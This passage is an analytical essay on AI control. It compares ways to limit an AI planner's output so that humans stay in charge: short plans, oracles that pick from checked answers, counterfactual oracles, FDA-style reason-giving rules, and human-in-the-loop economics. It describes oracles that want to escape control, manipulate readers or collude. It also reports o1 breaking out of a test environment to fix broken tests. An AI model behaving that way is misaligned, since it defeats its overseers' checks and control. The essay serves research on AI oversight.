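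## Narrower versions of the ban and what they cost

If a planner's written instructions contained less, stray copies of them would matter less. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined training a planner so that "only the broad details get through". He thought that part of a plan helps the people who carry it out and part works against them, and that the helpful part might sometimes be much larger. He admitted that the two parts couldn't be separated. Yudkowsky compared the idea to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good part.

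### Short, high-level plans

A planner limited in this way might recommend only that the town pay farmers for grass strips and keep some algicide in reserve. The staff would have to work out the doses, so they couldn't mechanically follow a finished procedure. However, a capable agent could still fill in the details without them.

Yudkowsky asks why people hadn't already thought of such a short plan. If they could have written it themselves, they didn't need a powerful planner. If finding it did take a powerful planner, that planner had to understand many complicated things and steer accurately through them, which makes it dangerous if its goal is wrong. This implies that, under the output ban, any plan detailed enough to help would be too detailed to be safe.

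The dilemma leaves out answers that are hard to find but easy to use. Suppose 200 farms drain into the reservoir and one of them causes most of the algae. Finding that farm might take thousands of measurements and a detailed model of the groundwater. But the answer is a single name, less than 8 bits of information, and the town can check it by testing the ditch below that farm. A mistaken or deliberately false answer would waste an afternoon. Gwern, summarising Bostrom, notes that people can also easily check an oracle's answers to some mathematical problems.

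The planner behind such an answer is still powerful, as Yudkowsky could reply, but 8 bits give it very little influence over anyone. He was also asking about a much bigger job, stopping other AI systems from destroying the world. He said that if a rock could do that, he could build "a very safe rock". Ngo said he had no particular world-saving plan in mind. The dilemma is therefore serious only when the hard part is carrying out a plan rather than finding one fact.

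The reservoir has both kinds of difficulty. After dealing with the worst farm, the town still has ten years of algae to manage, and the staff must write their own dosing tables. They could make a mistake with every dose they set, so the town would lose much of the benefit it wanted from the planner.

### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a much tighter limit in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume that an arbitrarily intelligent oracle wants to escape human control and that at least one possible output would let it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a list that people have checked beforehand. In the most extreme version, it can only answer yes or no.

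For the reservoir, the town's engineers could write four plans and let the planner pick one, a choice that carries 2 bits of information. A forty-page manual of 12,000 words would carry 12,000 bits even if each word settled only one yes-or-no question. Since the engineers wrote the procedures, the staff aren't following detailed instructions from the planner, and the planner produces no new text for later software to run. However, the town loses any idea that its own engineers didn't have.

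The oracle's reward can depend on what happens after people act on its answer, but some results are hard to judge. For choosing a research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one from the list, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. The waterworks could do the same with two inlets. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against questions where giving an answer can help make it true. If the planner names the contractor most likely to succeed, and the town then gives that contractor all the work, the planner has partly decided the outcome.

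Short answers can also add up to a long one. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe. Five bits can distinguish 32 answers, but their question has 1,024. They could ask two oracles for half of the answer each, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. But the whole answer could be dangerous even if each half is harmless, and if people can't check the first half on its own, the oracles could collude. Consulting an oracle repeatedly has the same weakness. Twenty weekly choices among eight doses come to 60 bits, even if an engineer has approved all eight.

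Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to check and reward each answer before asking the next question. They also require an episodic reward, so the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. This makes the design a poor fit for a ten-year plan. Dying algae release nutrients, so a heavy dose of algaecide can clear the water this week and feed a worse bloom next month. A reward based only on next Monday's algae count doesn't penalize the planner for that later bloom.

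Ngo hoped that training could produce a related kind of short-sightedness. He imagined a system that had learned to run experiments lasting hours or days but would forget what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting how far back a system can attend was an obvious precaution, and that builders should raise the limit slowly and no further than the job needs. He didn't think such precautions would make the system safe. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on windows of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then worked on windows of about 4,000.

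### Answers that nobody reads

The other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* tackles manipulation without shortening the answer. A counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. Most of the time the operators shut it down with no reward and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, they seal the answer instead. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the sealed answer against it. The reward is

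R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 if the answer stays sealed and 0 if people read it. S is a scoring rule that gives the best average result for an honest estimate, such as −(F − o)².

Suppose the waterworks asks for August's algae count. If nobody treats the water, the count will be 80. If the staff read a forecast above 50, they will treat the water and the count will be 20. An ordinary oracle whose score depends on the actual count can't give a correct answer. If it forecasts 80, the staff treat the water and the count is 20, and if it forecasts 20, they do nothing and the count is 80. Its best choice is about 50, which is wrong by about 30 either way. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 80, because that is the correct answer whenever it is scored. The staff read the forecast and treat the water, so the actual count is 20.

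Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network published a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network published a prediction of 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unpublished predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nothing were published. A network rewarded for accurate published predictions could have published 10.5 for that company, which would have raised the profit to 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

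Like Drexler's rule of scoring advice as if people will follow it, this design removes the reward for persuading the reader. It works for forecasts because a forecast for August can be checked in August even if nobody has read it, but a plan has no results until somebody carries it out. To score a sealed ten-year plan, the town would need a machine to follow it for ten years without showing it to anyone, which is what the output ban is meant to prevent.

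Even for forecasts, the oracle learns slowly. If the operators ask one question a week and seal one answer in a hundred, it gets training feedback about once every two years. When an answer is sealed, the staff must do without that week's forecast. They can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict that they will read the second's answer.

### Reasons that the reader can check

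US law already rewards software makers for giving reasons. Clinical decision-support software helps doctors and nurses choose diagnoses and treatments. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of it from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out four conditions for the exemption:

- The software doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
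- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that fails a condition can still be sold, but the rules for medical devices apply to it, so it may need clearance or approval first. The government can also withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. When deciding this, the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* requires the government to consider, among other things, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's output.

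Urgent decisions are a problem for this approach because they leave little time for review. According to an article in the National Law Review, software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition under an earlier version of the guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). FDA also considered automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine tells them. The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that the agency had added requirements to the third condition that are not in the statute.

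FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that FDA dropped its discussion of urgency and automation bias under the third condition, which would let more software qualify. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that urgency reappears under the fourth condition, because a professional making an urgent decision may be unable to review the reasons. Covington's reading seems better because it accounts for both the deleted passage and the new one. FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as urgent.

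FDA has become more lenient about single directives. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* explains that the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets all the other conditions. But FDA hasn't explained how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate. A second article in the National Law Review advises companies that software is likely to stay exempt if it relies on ordinary clinical information, "offers options rather than commands" and makes its reasoning clear.

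A rule requiring planners to give reasons for their instructions would allow a dosing manual that explains each dose but forbid a bare table of doses. It would help when people carry out the plan, but not when later software does, because software can follow a manual just as easily with or without reasons. The rule would also exclude emergency plans and any plan whose true justification is too complicated for people to understand, such as a chess computer's search through billions of positions.

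The town would also have to decide who the planner's output is for. The FDA's exemption covers only software for licensed, registered or certified professionals, and existing device policies still apply to software for patients. An engineer who understands the reasons can protect the reservoir only if she can also stop the crew from following the table.

The fourth condition concerns what the software is for, so the software could remain exempt even if a doctor accepted every recommendation without reading the reasons. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the European court looked at how heavily the banks relied on the scores. Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, so a rule about reasons would need some test of whether anyone still reads them.

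### One consultation, or several with checks

A rule against plans that send people back to the planner would stop it from controlling the reservoir through the staff. But the rule would also prevent Google Maps, the standard example of a harmless tool, from giving drivers a new route when traffic changes. Gwern describes drivers who follow such directions as "appendages" of the tool. Picking the best route for each driver separately can make traffic worse for everyone, and people in Los Angeles and elsewhere often accuse route finders of doing this.

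The town would lose the planner's help just when it needed a new plan. If a kind of algae arrives that the algicide doesn't kill, the staff would have to work out a response alone or keep using a table that no longer works. The rule is also easy to avoid, because the operator can ask what looks like a new question every Monday without being told to. To prevent this, the supplier would have to recognise that twenty questions, perhaps from several accounts, all concern one reservoir.

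Armstrong and O'Rourke's requirement that people check each answer before asking for the next suggests a less restrictive rule. The staff could record the planner's prediction for a dose, measure the water, and get an engineer's signature before consulting the planner again. This would work well where results appear within days but poorly where harm takes a season to show.

The FDA's treatment of measurements could help decide which consultations need closer supervision. The agency treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses them fails the first condition. Routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally don't count as a pattern by themselves. By analogy, a planner that reads a sensor every minute would face stricter rules than one that receives a report each spring, but weekly algae counts would be hard to classify.

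### Judging a plan by who adapts it

Regulators could also judge a plan by who observes the results and chooses the next action while it runs, regardless of file type. They would accept the plan if people make those choices and are free to choose differently, or if nothing in the plan adapts.

| Plan | Output ban | Rule about who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Program that opens a valve at six every day, whatever the water is like | Forbidden | Allowed |
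| Advice that the staff interpret for themselves | Allowed | Allowed |
| Complete dosing table that the staff apply without question | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Weekly consultation, with the staff dosing as instructed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Software that reads the water and picks each dose | Forbidden | Forbidden |

This rule addresses the main objection to the output ban because it applies equally to people, organizations and software. It would also permit machine-readable proofs, which a strict output ban might exclude for no good reason. But a program that never adapts can still be harmful, so the rule would have to be combined with ordinary safety checks.

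The main drawback of a ban that depends on whether staff question an output is uncertainty about what is legal. The US rule for firearm files depends on how much work a file leaves for a machine's operator, which an expert can judge from the file and the available software. But nobody can tell from a dosing table whether the staff will question it. The same table could be legal in one town and illegal in the next, and a legal table could become illegal if the staff stopped paying attention. To check, an inspector would have to visit, look at the log and perhaps plant an error to see whether the staff caught it.

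The rule also needs an exception for simple devices, since even a thermostat measures a result and chooses an action. Regulators could let software adapt if it has only a few possible actions and engineers have tested them all. That exception would admit a controller that applies a 27-row dosing table, which the output ban was meant to exclude. This seems a reasonable trade for a device that can only open a valve, but it wouldn't be for an agent that can also send emails and hire people.

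### Why firms remove the person

Even a well-designed rule would put those who follow it at a disadvantage if others ignored it. Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that most software acts without human approval because getting approval usually isn't worth it. Computers reallocate memory without asking the user. Factory robots do the work themselves instead of guiding a worker's movements with blinking lights on a bracelet. High-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overlook such software because they mostly notice the small part they interact with.

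Gwern makes the economic argument with Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Suppose a planner takes 30 minutes to produce a decision and a person takes 30 minutes to review it. If the planner becomes 100 times faster, the total falls from 60 minutes to 30.3, so the whole process is only about twice as fast. Before the improvement, removing the person would have halved the time. Afterwards, it makes the process about 100 times faster:

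30.3 / 0.3 = 101

The pressure to remove the reviewer therefore grows as planners improve, but only where speed is valuable. A trading firm may lose money over a one-second delay, but algae in the reservoir respond over days, so saving half an hour there makes almost no difference.

A reviewer can also start to make results worse. Gwern gives the history of advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Chess players could see when their help had stopped being useful because each game has a clear result, but a waterworks may not find out for years whether its engineer's corrections help.

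Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. An agent can decide which data to collect, how long to think about a question and which outside resources to use. It can also behave like a tool by only communicating, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool at any task, provided it learns when to stop acting.

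The output ban allows most of those actions, since the planner can still direct its own attention, choose its training examples and run programs while it works. It can no longer experiment on the reservoir itself. The staff can do much of this experimenting for it by sampling the streams it asks about, but that takes longer and means they have to consult it repeatedly again. Gwern's argument about intelligence is therefore much stronger against a system that can only learn from fixed data than against a planner under the output ban.

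The shift from advice to action is clearest in software development. Within a few years, Anthropic's staff went from pasting in a chatbot's snippets to letting agents edit whole files. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that developers can't simply choose to keep AI systems passive, because training them to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Outside software, the evidence is thinner. Many firms use programs to schedule or monitor staff, but that doesn't show how many decisions they have handed over. A few shops are run by an AI, but these are experiments that their owners supervise closely.

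### A rule for everyone

Gwern grants that regulation or fear of disaster might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain. A rule that binds every competitor would change who pays. Suppose two contractors bid to run the reservoir. The work costs $100,000 a year with a person checking each decision and $80,000 with an agent alone. A contractor who keeps the person voluntarily loses the bid. If the law requires both contractors to keep the person, neither is at a disadvantage, and the town pays $20,000 more for the human check.

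People often accept disadvantages like this. In a comment on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Tallinn argued that people prefer others to follow rules because rule-followers are easier to trust and coordinate with, and that they willingly accept the resulting "competence tax". The town's residents might feel the same about their drinking water. But a law can remove the disadvantage only among competitors it covers. A country that requires human checks may still lose business to one that doesn't, and if agents would keep the water cleaner, everyone under the rule loses that benefit.

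The law also increases the reward for cheating, because a contractor who secretly uses an agent can charge $100,000 for work that costs $80,000. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten each year, the fine must exceed $200,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If they catch one in a hundred, it must exceed $2 million. Inspectors can see who controls a valve, so a fine just over $200,000 might be enough for a waterworks. Cheating would be much harder to detect in a plan that works through emails and payments.

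*LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models that only plan, but doubts that this would last. It suggests that speeding up research on agents and slowing down planning tools might be safer, because agents would then arrive before they have very powerful planners to use. That would follow if nothing can hold agents back for long. If a government can enforce limits on agents, speeding them up would waste the extra time those limits provide.

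The clinical exemption offers a less demanding policy than a ban. A company has to meet the device rules if it sells software that acts in doctors' place, but not if it sells them advice they can check. If meeting similar rules cost the second contractor more than $20,000 a year, keeping a person at the reservoir would be cheaper.
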